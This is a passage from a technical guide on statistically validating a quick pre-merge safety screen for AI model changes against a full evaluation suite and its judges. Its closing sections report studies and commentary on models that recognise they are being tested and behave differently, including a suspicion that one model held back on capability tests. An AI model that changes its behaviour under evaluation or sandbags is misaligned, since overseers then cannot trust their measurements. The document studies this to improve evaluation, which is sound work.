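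Each audited change represents ten that passed, so the team should multiply the second row by ten. The four misses become 40, sensitivity returns to 80% (160 / 200), and specificity returns to 95%.

Begg and Greenes published a general form of this correction in the journal *Biometrics* in 1983. Applied to a safety screen, it is:

sensitivity = (F × r₁) / (F × r₁ + P × r₂)

Here F is the share of all changes that the screen flags, and P is the share that it passes. Among the changes the team checked, r₁ is the share of flagged changes that were regressions, and r₂ is the share of passed changes that were. In the example, F × r₁ is 0.065 × 160/650, or 0.016, and P × r₂ is 0.935 × 4/935, or 0.004. Sensitivity is therefore 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.004), or 80%. The formula also works when the team has checked only some of the flagged changes.

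The corrected figure is right on average but imprecise, because it depends on only four observed misses. Finding four misses in 935 audits is consistent with roughly 11 to 102 misses among all 9,350 passes, so the sensitivity could be from about 61% to 94%. Auditing a quarter of the passes would find about ten misses and narrow the interval to roughly 69% to 89%, but would take 2,338 full runs.

*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) shows how unstable the correction becomes when there are very few misses. In its example of 500 patients, 40 of the 400 with normal scans had biopsies. The corrected sensitivity was 77% if those biopsies found two missed cancers and 87% if they found one. The paper also describes a published study of a cervical cancer test that found no misses and reported a corrected sensitivity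 of 100%. A single miss would have reduced that figure to 70%.

In one set of simulations, only a tenth of 5,000 patients took the reliable test, mostly those with high scores on the cheap one. The corrected estimate of overall accuracy was about as precise as an estimate from 100 patients who all took both tests. Precision depended more on the number of observed misses than on the share of patients checked.

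The same thing would happen to a team that audited only 1% of its passes. In the 10,000-change example, it would find no misses about two-thirds of the time and report a sensitivity of 100%. If it found one miss, that miss would count as 100, and the estimated sensitivity would drop to about 62%. The team should always report the number of misses it observed and the interval, because the corrected percentage alone can look far more certain than it is.

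### Why the audit should be random

The Begg and Greenes correction assumes that, among changes with the same screen result, regressions are as likely to be checked as other changes. Doctors break this assumption when they order extra tests for patients who look ill, and engineers would break it by sending suspicious changes to the full suite. Suppose engineers chose 935 changes that passed the screen by instinct and found 12 of the 40 regressions it missed. Multiplying by ten would give an estimate of 120 misses and a sensitivity of 57%. If they chose easy changes and found only one miss, the estimated sensitivity would be 94%.

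As de Groot and colleagues point out, researchers can't test this assumption with the data they have, because they would need the missing results. A random audit makes the assumption true by design. A program should draw the sample as soon as the screen reports a pass, and no one should be able to replace a selected change with another. The audit doesn't need to delay the merge, since its purpose is to measure the screen. Engineers can still send other changes that worry them to the full suite, but they should leave those results out of the estimate unless the program also selected the change.

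Medical laboratories have long audited negative results in this way. The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, requires laboratories to re-examine at least 10% of the cervical slides each technologist reads as negative. They must choose the slides at random from the whole caseload and include slides from patients at increased risk.

A team can make its audit more efficient by checking some groups of passes more often, provided it knows each change's chance of selection. Suppose the 1,000 passes closest to the pass mark contain 30 of the 40 misses. Auditing half of them and 435 of the other 8,350 would still take 935 runs, but would find 15 or 16 misses on average rather than four. Each miss found in the first group would count as two, and each in the second as about 19. The new plan would reduce the standard deviation of the estimated number of misses from about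 19 to 15. The improvement is modest because each miss found in the second group still has a large effect on the estimate. The team shouldn't drop that group, because it may contain regressions in behaviour that the screen doesn't test.

In the 10,000-change example, a 10% audit requires about four full runs each working day, which is more than many teams can run. With only 100 audits a year and no misses found, the upper bound from the rule of three is regressions in 3% of passes, or about 280 misses. The screen's sensitivity could be as low as 36%. A team with so few audits is better off estimating sensitivity mainly from past and planted regressions, but the audits are still worth doing because even one miss gives the team a real regression to study and add to the next validation.

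## Measuring agreement between the screen and the full suite

When a team has run the screen and the full suite on the same changes, the right statistic for measuring agreement depends on whether the team claims that the screen predicts the order of the changes, their scores or the decisions about them.

The table shows ten invented changes. Each figure is the rise in the unsafe rate, in percentage points, from the old version to the new one. The margin is one point, so H, I and J are safety regressions. The screen flags any measured rise above one point.

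| Change | Full suite | Screen | Screen minus full suite |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −0.5 | −0.2 | 0.3 |
| B | −0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| C | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| E | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| F | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| G | 0.7 | 0.2 | −0.5 |
| H | 1.2 | 0.6 | −0.6 |
| I | 1.8 | 1.6 | −0.2 |
| J | 3.2 | 2.4 | −0.8 |

### Order

Spearman's correlation compares ranks. With n changes and no ties, it is:

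ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here d is the difference between a change's two ranks. Change E ranks fifth on the full suite and eighth on the screen, so its d² is 9. The ten d² values add up to 32, which gives 1 − 192/990, or 0.81.

Kendall's correlation counts the pairs that the two tests put in the same order and the pairs they put in opposite orders. The counts are 37 and 8 out of 45 possible pairs, so τ = (37 − 8) / 45, or 0.64. The share of pairs in the same order, 82% here, is easier to interpret. *EvalBuilder* (2026), a study of small benchmarks written by language models, reports this share alongside Spearman's correlation. It counts a tie on the small benchmark as an error if the reference benchmark separates the two models. This rule suits a safety screen, which will often find no failures in either of two versions that the full suite can tell apart.

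Two sets of scores can correlate perfectly even when every score in one set is wrong. Bland and Altman (1986), in *Statistical methods for assessing agreement between two methods of clinical measurement*, give the example of skinfold calipers, which measure two thicknesses of fat. The readings correlate perfectly with the thickness of a single layer but are always twice as large. Similarly, a screen that always finds half the failures would correlate perfectly with the full suite but understate the number of failures by half.

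### Scores

The simplest measure of agreement on scores is the mean absolute error, the average of the differences, ignoring their signs. In the example it is 4.6 / 10, or 0.46 points.

Bland and Altman's own method separates a constant bias from scatter. It takes the mean of the differences, d̄, and their standard deviation, s, and calculates the limits of agreement:

d̄ ± 1.96s

In the example, d̄ is −0.10 and s is 0.57, so the limits are −1.2 and +1.0 points. If the differences are roughly normally distributed, about 95% of the screen's results should fall between 1.2 points too low and 1.0 point too high. A change that shows no rise on the screen could therefore easily be a safety regression, even though the rank correlation is 0.81. Bland and Altman found a similar problem with two meters that measure how fast people can breathe out. The readings had a correlation of 0.94, but one meter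 could read about 80 litres per minute below the other or 76 above it, which was too much for clinical use.

Each limit is an estimate with a standard error of about √(3s²/n), which is 0.31 points here. The 95% interval for the upper limit runs from 0.3 to 1.7 points, so ten changes are far too few to estimate it precisely. With 200 changes and the same scatter, the 95% interval for each limit would extend only about 0.14 points either way.

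The team should also plot each difference against the average of the two results, because the size or direction of the error may depend on how large the rise is. In the example, the screen underestimates all three regressions. A screen that underestimates large rises is dangerous because it makes regressions look harmless. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* shows how a correlation can hide an error that changes with the size of the measurement. In one example, two raters' scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.94, even though their disagreement ran in one direction for low values and in the other for high values.

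### Decisions

The screen flags E, I and J. It catches two of the three regressions, for a sensitivity of 67%, and passes six of the seven harmless changes, for a specificity of 86%. These calculations are valid only if the team ran the full suite on every change. If the team ran it less often on changes that passed the screen than on flagged ones, it first has to correct the counts for verification bias.

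Both percentages need confidence intervals. For x catches out of n regressions, the lower end of the exact 95% interval is the sensitivity at which x or more catches would have a 2.5% chance. The upper end is the sensitivity at which x or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For two catches out of three, the interval runs from 9% to 99%, so we can infer almost nothing from the example about the screen's true sensitivity. The interval for specificity runs from 42% to nearly 100%.

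Many researchers summarise agreement on decisions with Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

The two tests agree on eight of the ten changes, so pₒ is 0.8. Each test fails three changes and passes seven, so two unrelated tests with those rates would agree 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). Kappa is (0.8 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58), or 0.52.

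Kappa depends heavily on how common regressions are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* illustrates this with two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when 52 of the 53 agreements were "yes", and 0.77 when the data were rearranged so that the agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no". The next table shows the same effect for a screen with 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity.

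| Share of changes that are regressions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 94.7% | 0.36 |
| 10% | 93.5% | 0.68 |
| 50% | 87.5% | 0.75 |

The screen is equally good in all three rows, but kappa doubles while raw agreement falls. A team could raise its kappa just by adding planted regressions to the study. Both kappa and raw agreement also give misses and false alarms equal weight. Sensitivity and specificity are much more useful for a pre-merge check.

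### Why a high correlation across models says little about a change

A correlation depends on how accurate the screen is and on how much the tested systems differ. If we remove the two largest regressions, I and J, from the example, Spearman's correlation drops from 0.81 to 0.62, while the mean absolute error barely changes, from 0.46 to 0.45 points. Statisticians call this range restriction. It also shows up in Bland and Altman's data, where the correlation was 0.94 for everyone, but 0.88 among people with readings below 500 litres per minute and 0.90 among those with higher readings.

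Suppose the full suite is exact and the screen adds an independent error with standard deviation e. If the true results have a standard deviation of σ, the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two tests is:

r = σ / √(σ² + e²)

If a screen has an error of two points, its correlation with the full suite would be 0.995 across unrelated models whose unsafe rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. Across successive versions of one system, where the standard deviation might be half a point, the correlation would be 0.24. Testing every version on the same items might halve the error, but that would raise the correlation only to 0.45.

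This is why the correlations of 0.9 or more that Spagliardi and colleagues and Beyer and colleagues found across different models are little evidence of how well a screen works as a pre-merge check. A team's own study can also mislead it if it includes a few planted regressions of ten points each, because these widen the range of scores and almost any screen will then show a high correlation.

A screen whose scores correlate poorly with the full suite's across ordinary changes may still be useful, because it might catch most three-point regressions. If nearly all of the ordinary changes are harmless, the correlation mostly reflects how the two tests order differences too small to matter.

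### Detecting a rise from 5% to 7%

Suppose a change raises a system's unsafe rate from 5% to 7%, and the team tests each version on its own random draw of 100 items. The standard error of the difference between the two measured rates is:

√(0.05 × 0.95/100 + 0.07 × 0.93/100) = 0.034, or 3.4 percentage points

A one-sided test at the 5% level detects a rise when the measured difference exceeds 1.645 standard errors, which is 5.5 points here. The true rise is only two points, so the test detects it about 15% of the time. With 10,000 items per version, the threshold falls to 0.55 points, and the test almost always detects the rise. To detect it 80% of the time, the team would need about 1,740 items per version.

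Published comparisons have similar limits. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned two open models and measured how their behaviour changed. With 35 harmful requests, the smallest change in refusal rate that the test could detect 80% of the time was 11 to 23 percentage points, depending on the comparison. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many requests, so reducing it from 11 points to one would take more than 4,000 requests.

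*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) checked 40 comparisons between models on a public leaderboard. In all seven where the scores differed by two points or less, the benchmark was too small to detect a gap of that size reliably. One of the benchmarks had 10,042 questions.

### Comparing versions on the same items

Giving both versions of a model the same items makes small changes easier to detect. Most items will have the same result on both versions and give no evidence about which is worse, so McNemar's test uses only the items whose results differ. Let b be the number that were safe on the old version and unsafe on the new one, and c the number that went the other way. If the two versions are equally safe, each differing item is equally likely to be of either kind, so the p-value is the chance of getting at least b heads in b + c fair coin tosses. Kübler,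 Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, recommend this exact, one-sided form for checking whether a modified model has become worse.

Suppose the old version fails 15 of 300 items and the new one fails 21. If the team ignores which items failed, the p-value is about 0.15, which is weak evidence of a rise. But if 14 of the items failed on both versions, then seven items are newly unsafe and one is newly safe. If each of these eight changes were equally likely to go either way, the chance of at least seven being newly unsafe would be 9/256, or 0.035, which is much stronger evidence.

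The next table gives the chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 7%. In the last column, 2.5% of items become unsafe and 0.5% become safe.

| Items per version | Separate random draws | Same items, exact McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 15% | 7% |
| 300 | 27% | 52% |
| 1,000 | 59% | 98% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

Pairing doesn't help with 100 items because only three results would change on average, and the exact test needs at least five changes to give a signal. The figure for separate draws comes from an approximation that is less strict when counts are small. With 300 items or more, pairing is a large improvement. Kotawala found that separate draws needed a median of 2.15 times as many items as comparisons on shared items.

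How much pairing helps depends on the share of items that change, f. For a true rise of δ on N items, the chance of detection is approximately:

Φ(δ√(N/f) − 1.645)

Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If random variation in the answers raised f from 3% to 9%, the chance with 1,000 items would fall from 98% to about 68%. Some variation is unavoidable. When Kübler and colleagues reran a model, 1.3% of its results changed, and up to 2.8% changed when they switched the hardware or the serving software. They used capability tests, so a team should measure the variation on its own safety items by running the old version twice.

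Kübler and colleagues also suggest dropping items whose results rarely change. On one large benchmark, they identified nearly half the questions as stable over ten runs. Removing them would have kept 86% of the results that changed when they compressed the model to 4-bit numbers. This works well for shortening a test of general decline, but a safety screen should keep the stable items in its category quotas.

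McNemar's test also assumes that items are independent, but rewordings of the same request are not. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on one reading test. The team can handle this by keeping one wording of each request or by resampling whole groups of rewordings when it calculates confidence intervals.

McNemar's test asks whether the unsafe rate rose at all, but a safety regression is a rise beyond the margin. The team therefore also needs an interval for the size of the rise. The estimate is (b − c)/N, and its standard error is:

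√(b + c − (b − c)²/N) / N

With seven newly unsafe items and one newly safe item out of 300, the estimated rise in the unsafe rate is 2.0 points, with a 90% interval of about 0.5 to 3.5 points. The new version is probably worse, but the team can't be confident that the rise exceeds a one-point margin.

A large rise may still be possible when a result shows no significant rise. If 3% of items changed, with equal numbers becoming safe and unsafe, the team would need about 810 items to put the upper end of that 90% interval below one point. Kaplan reports a similar bound for each comparison that found no change. For example, one fine-tuned model was within three points of its reference on a test of self-interested behaviour. This bound covered only the settings used in the test. When Kaplan switched off step-by-step reasoning, the model gave the desired answer 30 points less often than the reference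 did.

### When the screen shares answers with the full suite

A screen that reuses the full suite's answers partly correlates with itself. To see how large the effect can be, suppose a team compares many versions that are equally safe, so their scores differ only by chance. If the screen is a random k of the suite's N items and the results are independent, the expected correlation is:

r = √(k/N)

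A 300-item screen drawn from a 4,000-item suite would have a correlation of 0.27 with the full suite even if results on different items were unrelated, because the suite score includes the screen's items. For a 100-item screen drawn from a 400-item suite, the correlation would be 0.5.

Spagliardi and colleagues compared each set of selected items with the full benchmark that contained it. By this formula, overlap alone would produce a correlation of 0.03 for six of the 5,694 AIR-Bench items, but 0.45 for 20 of the 100 SimpleSafetyTests items. The models in the study differed in safety, so the overlap probably inflated the published correlations by much less than that. The overlap is still a reason to trust the results more for large benchmarks than for small ones.

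A fresh run of the screen, which a sound comparison needs anyway, corrects the problem. The team can also remove the screen's items from the full-suite score. If the suite found 200 failures in 4,000 items and 24 of them were on the screen's 300 items, the remaining rate is 176 / 3,700, or 4.8%. Comparing the screen's failure rate with this figure shows whether the screen predicts results on items it doesn't contain. Doing both is best, since the screen is quick to rerun and the subtraction needs no new runs.

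### How noise limits the correlation

Random variation in either test lowers the correlation between them. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from real differences between the systems. A team can estimate it by running the test twice on the same set of changes and correlating the two sets of scores. If the errors in the screen and the full suite are independent, the highest correlation to expect between them is:

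√(screen's reliability × full suite's reliability)

With reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.9, the ceiling on the correlation is √0.54, or 0.73. Even a screen that measured exactly the same thing as the full suite would not be expected to do better. If the team observes a correlation of 0.55, dividing it by the ceiling gives an estimated correlation without noise of about 0.75. A longer version of the screen might approach this corrected figure, but the team should not present it as the current screen's performance, because noise still affects that screen's decisions.

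Range restriction lowers reliability too. Suppose the true effects of a team's changes have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and random error adds a standard deviation of 1 point to the screen's results and 0.27 points to the full suite's. The reliabilities are 0.2 and 0.77, which puts the ceiling on the correlation at only 0.39. A team that expected a correlation of 0.9, based on published work on different models, might discard a good set of items.

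Adding items is usually the best remedy. Doubling a test raises its reliability from R to 2R / (1 + R) if the new items measure the same thing as the old ones. A reliability of 0.6 would rise to 0.75, and the ceiling would rise from 0.73 to 0.82. Kaplan found that the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability in comparisons, and that most of the rest came from randomness in the models' answers. More questions would therefore improve precision more than a better judge would.

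Kaplan also recommends a null test, which compares two independent runs of the same model. The true difference is zero, so any measured difference is noise. In 40 such comparisons of self-interested behaviour, the 95% interval excluded zero twice, as expected by chance. A team can test its screen the same way by comparing the old version with itself 50 times and counting the flags.

### Categories hidden in the total

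Suppose a change raises the unsafe rate on medical questions from 2% to 30%, and 100 of the suite's 4,000 items are medical. The overall rate rises by 0.7 points, which is within a one-point margin. Even with the full suite's results, the team would classify this change as harmless unless it had also set a margin for each category.

Real evaluations show the same pattern. In a preliminary test, Kaplan trained a model on harmful advice and measured seven kinds of behaviour. The overall score did not change, although two of the seven clearly got worse. Kübler and colleagues tested a compressed model on six benchmarks and found a drop of 0.11 points in overall accuracy. McNemar's test on the pooled results gave a p-value of 0.21. A "max drop" test, which checks whether the worst decline on any one benchmark is larger than chance would produce, gave 0.014. A safety screen should use both tests,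 because the pooled test is better at detecting a small decline across all categories and the max drop test is better at detecting a decline in only one.

A team that tests each category separately has to allow for the number of tests. With 14 categories and a 5% threshold for each, a harmless change has up to a 51% chance of producing at least one false signal if the tests are independent. Dividing the threshold by 14 corrects for this, but a category then needs at least nine newly unsafe items to give a signal, even if no items became safe. A category with only ten items in the screen will almost never reach that. For small categories, the team should report counts and have someone read every new failure. Finding no failures in ten items rules out only failure rates above about 26%.

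The validation study also needs results for each category. A screen that catches 52 of 58 regressions has a sensitivity of 90%, with an interval from 79% to 96%. But if four of the six misses are the study's only medical regressions, the screen may be unable to detect medical regressions at all. If the regressions are independent, a screen with 90% sensitivity in that category would miss all four only once in 10,000 times. A team should therefore not dismiss this result because the sample is small, or hide it by merging medical advice with a larger category after seeing the data.

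For each category, the report should give the number of screen items, the number of regressions, the number the screen caught and the exact interval. If a category had no regressions in the study, the report should mark it "not tested", since readers could take a blank or a dash to mean that the screen had no misses there.

### A results table for the validation report

The table below uses invented figures to show how to report a study of 200 harmless changes and 58 regressions, 18 real and 40 planted. It omits kappa and raw agreement because both depend on how many regressions the team chose to include. The estimated share of passed changes that are regressions in normal use is based on the sensitivity for real regressions, the specificity, and an assumed regression rate of 2%. The interval for this estimate reflects only the uncertainty in sensitivity.

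| What it measures | Statistic | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Spearman's correlation, using a fresh run of the screen | 0.65 | 0.57 to 0.72 |
| Scores | Mean difference, screen minus full suite | −0.1 points | −0.2 to 0.0 |
| Scores | Limits of agreement | −2.1 and +1.9 points | Each ±0.2 |
| Scores | Mean absolute error | 0.8 points | 0.7 to 0.9 |
| Decisions | Real regressions caught | 14 of 18 (78%) | 52% to 94% |
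| Decisions | Planted regressions caught | 38 of 40 (95%) | 83% to 99% |
| Decisions | Harmless changes passed | 190 of 200 (95%) | 91% to 98% |
| Decisions | Regressions among passed changes in normal use | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.0% |
| Noise | Flags when the old version runs against itself | 2 of 50 (4%) | 0.5% to 14% |
| Violence (90 screen items) | Regressions caught | 23 of 24 (96%) | 79% to 100% |
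| Fraud (80 screen items) | Regressions caught | 17 of 18 (94%) | 73% to 100% |
| Self-harm (70 screen items) | Regressions caught | 12 of 12 (100%) | 74% to 100% |
| Medical advice (10 screen items) | Regressions caught | 0 of 4 (0%) | 0% to 60% |
| Privacy (50 screen items) | Regressions caught | Not tested | Unknown |

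## When the full suite is itself wrong

Every figure in a validation report measures agreement with the full suite, but the suite can be wrong. Random variation can push a harmless change over the margin. The judge can mislabel answers, the suite can omit a kind of harm, and the model can behave differently because it detects a test. We need to distinguish changes that fail the suite from true regressions, which make the system worse by more than the margin, to see how these errors affect the figures.

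### How a good screen can look bad

Suppose again that a team makes 10,000 changes, of which 200 (2%) are true regressions. The full suite has 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, so it flags 180 of the regressions and 98 of the 9,800 harmless changes. The screen has a true sensitivity of 80% and a true specificity of 95%. Assume for now that the two tests err independently, so that within each group (regressions and harmless changes), the screen is equally likely to err whether or not the suite does.

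The screen flags 144 of the 180 regressions that the suite fails, and about five of the 98 harmless changes that it fails. The team can't tell these two groups apart. It sees that the suite failed 278 changes and the screen flagged 149 of them, and calculates a sensitivity of 54%. The general formula is:

apparent sensitivity = (πS₁S₂ + (1 − π)(1 − C₁)(1 − C₂)) / (πS₁ + (1 − π)(1 − C₁))

Here π is the share of changes that are true regressions, S₁ and C₁ are the suite's sensitivity and specificity, and S₂ and C₂ are the screen's.

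The suite's false alarms cause the whole drop in apparent sensitivity. Harmless changes are so common that a 1% error rate among them produces more than a third of the suite's failures, and the screen correctly passes most of the harmless changes that the suite fails. Without false alarms, the apparent sensitivity would be exactly 80%, even if the suite still missed one regression in ten. With them, even a perfect screen would appear to catch only 65% of regressions.

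A team that gets a figure like 54% should therefore rerun the suite on the changes that failed it before rejecting the screen. If the suite's errors are random from run to run, about one of the 98 harmless changes will fail again, as will 162 of the regressions. Counting only double failures raises the apparent sensitivity to almost 80% and requires 278 extra runs. Planting regressions in the study also helps. If half the changes are true regressions, the same screen and suite give an apparent sensitivity of 79% without reruns.

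### Errors that both tests share

Rerunning the suite doesn't help when the same cause produces errors in both tests every time. Suppose the screen and the suite share a judge that misses harmful medical advice when the tone is polite and flags a certain harmless style of answer as harmful. The next table holds each test's true sensitivity and specificity fixed and varies only how much their errors overlap.

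| Changes | Number | Screen flags, independent errors | Screen flags, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressions that the suite fails | 180 | 144 | 160 |
| Regressions that the suite passes | 20 | 16 | 0 |
| Harmless changes that the suite fails | 98 | 5 | 90 |
| Harmless changes that the suite passes | 9,702 | 485 | 400 |
| Apparent sensitivity | | 54% | 90% |

When the screen and the full suite share errors, the screen appears to catch 90% of regressions but actually catches 80%. The 20 regressions that pass both tests look like correct passes, and the 90 harmless changes that fail both look like correct flags.

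Real tests probably fall somewhere between these two columns, even when they use different judges. A change that raises the unsafe rate by 0.9 points is harmless under a one-point margin, but both tests have a good chance of measuring a rise above one point. The two tests tend to misclassify the same changes because those changes are close to the margin.

A judge's consistent errors, like a screen's consistent shortfall, matter little in a pre-merge check. If a judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly labels 2% of safe answers as harmful, a rise in the true rate of harmful answers from 5% to 7% appears as a rise from 6.4% to 8.2%.

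A change that makes the judge less accurate is much more dangerous. Suppose the change that raises the true rate to 7% also makes the assistant begin every answer with a safety warning, and the judge now catches only 60% of harmful answers. The measured rate is then 6.1%, which makes the system appear slightly safer than before, so the change will pass both the screen and the suite.

### How often judges and suites disagree

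*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (Shaik, Li and Luo, 2026) tested 26 open models, with 124 million to 4 billion parameters, on five safety and bias suites. Automated judges scored 715,312 responses from four of the suites: AIR-Bench, HarmBench, SALAD-Bench and Simple Safety Tests. A response scored 1 if it was safe, 0 if harmful, and 0.5 if ambiguous or irrelevant. The fifth suite, BBQ, is multiple-choice and needed no judge.

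The most common problem was that the judge couldn't place a response clearly on either side. Averaged over the 26 models, the share of these ambiguous responses was 55% on HarmBench, 35% on AIR-Bench and 29% on SALAD-Bench. It was about 6% on Simple Safety Tests, whose prompts are short and blunt, but that figure covers only 16 of the models.

Small models produce a lot of gibberish, so "ambiguous" is often the right label. But gibberish then counts as half safe in an average score. GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model that OpenAI trained only to continue text, scored 0.59 on AIR-Bench, while Llama 3.2 3B Instruct scored 0.53, even though GPT-2 gave safe answers to only 24% of the prompts and Llama to 50%. More than half of GPT-2's score came from ambiguous answers.

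How researchers score these middle cases affects the rankings. Shaik and colleagues tried several scoring methods on HarmBench, such as counting ambiguous answers as safe, counting them as harmful, and dropping them. Among 16 models, the average gap between a model's best and worst rank was 7.4 places with GPT-4o as the judge and 4.5 with Llama 3.1 405B. On Simple Safety Tests, the gap was about one place with either judge.

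This also matters for successive versions of one system. If a change damages a model's fluency, some of its harmful answers may turn into nonsense, which will raise the average safety score. The team should report the shares of safe, harmful and ambiguous answers so it can see when this happens.

The suites also ranked the models differently. The scores in the paper's appendix give a rank correlation of about 0.7 between AIR-Bench and HarmBench, 0.6 between SALAD-Bench and HarmBench, and only 0.3 between AIR-Bench and SALAD-Bench. OLMo 2 1B came fourth out of 26 on AIR-Bench and 24th on SALAD-Bench. Some of this disagreement may come from the scoring. SALAD-Bench used a different judge, which gives each response a probability of being unsafe, and the researchers converted these probabilities into three labels using different cut-offs for each model.

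GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B both judged the same 6,400 HarmBench responses and gave the same label 75% of the time, but they agreed much less on which responses were harmful. GPT-4o labelled 432 responses harmful and Llama labelled 997, so a team that switched from GPT-4o to Llama could more than double its measured rate of harmful responses. The two judges agreed on only 234 harmful responses, or 20% of those that at least one of them labelled harmful.

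On Simple Safety Tests, the two judges agreed 81% of the time, but on 11% of responses one chose "safe" and the other "harmful". At least one judge was wrong each time they contradicted each other this way, so their average error rate was at least 5.5%. The study had no human labels, so it can't show which judge was wrong more often.

Larger models give far fewer ambiguous answers, at least on AIR-Bench, so the figures on ambiguity probably don't apply to them. But thorough evaluations of a large model can still give conflicting results about the same change. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi describes several evaluations that compare the biology capabilities of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with those of the earlier GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline. Of two outside evaluators, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found a mixture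 of gains and losses. The blogger's best guess is that the new model recognised the tests and held back. The evaluations may also have measured different skills.

Two suites can disagree without either being wrong if they test different behaviour. The security company Gray Swan compares large models on 17 criteria. According to Fakti's news report on the results, *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*, GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest rate of cheating on tasks, while two of Google's Gemini 4 models stand out for resisting malicious instructions. A team should decide which behaviour it cares about before treating either kind of test as the reference.

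### Checking the suite's verdicts

One remedy is to have people review the changes on which the screen and the suite disagree. This works well if the errors are independent. In the first example, the screen and the suite disagree on about 630 changes. If reviewers settle all of them correctly, the estimated sensitivity rises from 54% to 82%, close to the true 80%.

When the screen and the suite make the same errors, the same procedure makes the estimate worse. The reviewers confirm the 20 regressions that only the suite caught and clear the eight harmless changes that only the suite failed. But they never see the 90 harmless changes that both failed or the 20 regressions that both missed, and the estimated sensitivity rises from 90% to 93%.

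The team therefore has to review some cases where the two tests agree as well. It can check all 250 changes that both tests flagged in this example. The shared misses are much harder to find, because there are only 20 among the 9,322 changes that both tests passed. A random sample of 500 would contain about one of them on average, and none about a third of the time. It makes sense to also check some changes that altered the style of the answers or added a new subject, while keeping these targeted checks out of the estimate from the random sample.

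Reviewing a change means reading answers from the old and new versions. If the judge's label changed on 3% of 4,000 items, reviewers have 120 pairs of answers to read, which two people might do in a day. They should also read a random sample of pairs labelled safe on both versions, because the label won't change if the judge fails to detect a new fault. Reviewers shouldn't know which version produced an answer or how the judge labelled it. Because people make mistakes too, two reviewers should label each answer separately and a third should settle disagreements.

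A second judge can label the stored answers, so the team doesn't have to run the system again, and reviewers can then focus on the answers where the judges disagree. Ideally, the second judge is a model from a different developer with different instructions, since closely related judges may make the same mistakes. Even then, the team should review a sample of the answers where the judges agree.

A more mathematical remedy is a latent-class model, which estimates the accuracy of several tests without assuming that any of them is correct. It treats each change as belonging to one of two hidden classes, regression or harmless, and finds the regression rate, sensitivities and specificities that best explain how often each combination of results occurs. Two tests produce four combinations, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the data supply only three independent numbers for five unknowns, and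 many different answers fit equally well. Three tests supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough.

The standard version of the model assumes that the tests' errors are independent within each class. Suppose the team adds an outside evaluation with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, whose errors are unrelated to those of the other two tests. If the screen's errors and the suite's are also independent of each other, the model will recover the screen's true sensitivity of 80% and specificity of 95%, given enough data. If they overlap as in the table, the model will treat the errors the two tests share as correct results. It will then estimate that the suite is almost perfect, that the screen catches about 90% of regressions, and that the outside evaluation catches fewer than 60%.

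Some latent-class models allow for correlated errors, but they have more unknowns, so the team must run more tests or assume how strong the correlation is. A latent-class estimate is a useful check when the tests work in truly different ways, but it can't replace human review when the tests share a judge.

### Models that recognise a test

Human reviewers can correct the label on an answer, but they can't tell from the answer how the model would have responded to a real user. Many models detect signs that they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and some then behave differently.

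Early evidence suggested that models look safer when they recognise a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*, Anthropic found in 2025 that this model generally behaved "unusually well" after recognising a test. The model showed this awareness openly about 13% of the time. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to suspicion of fake content, the model mentioned tests less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It was still at least as well aligned as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its good results.

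A more recent study of OpenAI models found the opposite effect. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how six models behaved in a safety test and in similar situations during real use. The test measured whether an AI agent respects warnings it encounters during a long task. The data on real use came from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

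All six models did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

The models' guesses about the purpose of the test seem to have mattered more than whether they recognized it as a test. Models that correctly inferred that it was about respecting warnings succeeded 61.3% of the time, compared with 22.8% for those that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warnings for part of an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen tested this directly, telling an agent that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the right purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it the wrong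 one lowered it substantially. This experiment is stronger evidence than the gap between test cases and real ones, because the researchers could match those cases only roughly.

A team therefore can't assume that recognition makes its suite too lenient or too strict, or that the effect stays the same from one version to the next. thezvi quotes OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra and similar results on most alignment tests. Those results would be more reassuring if the level of recognition had stayed the same.

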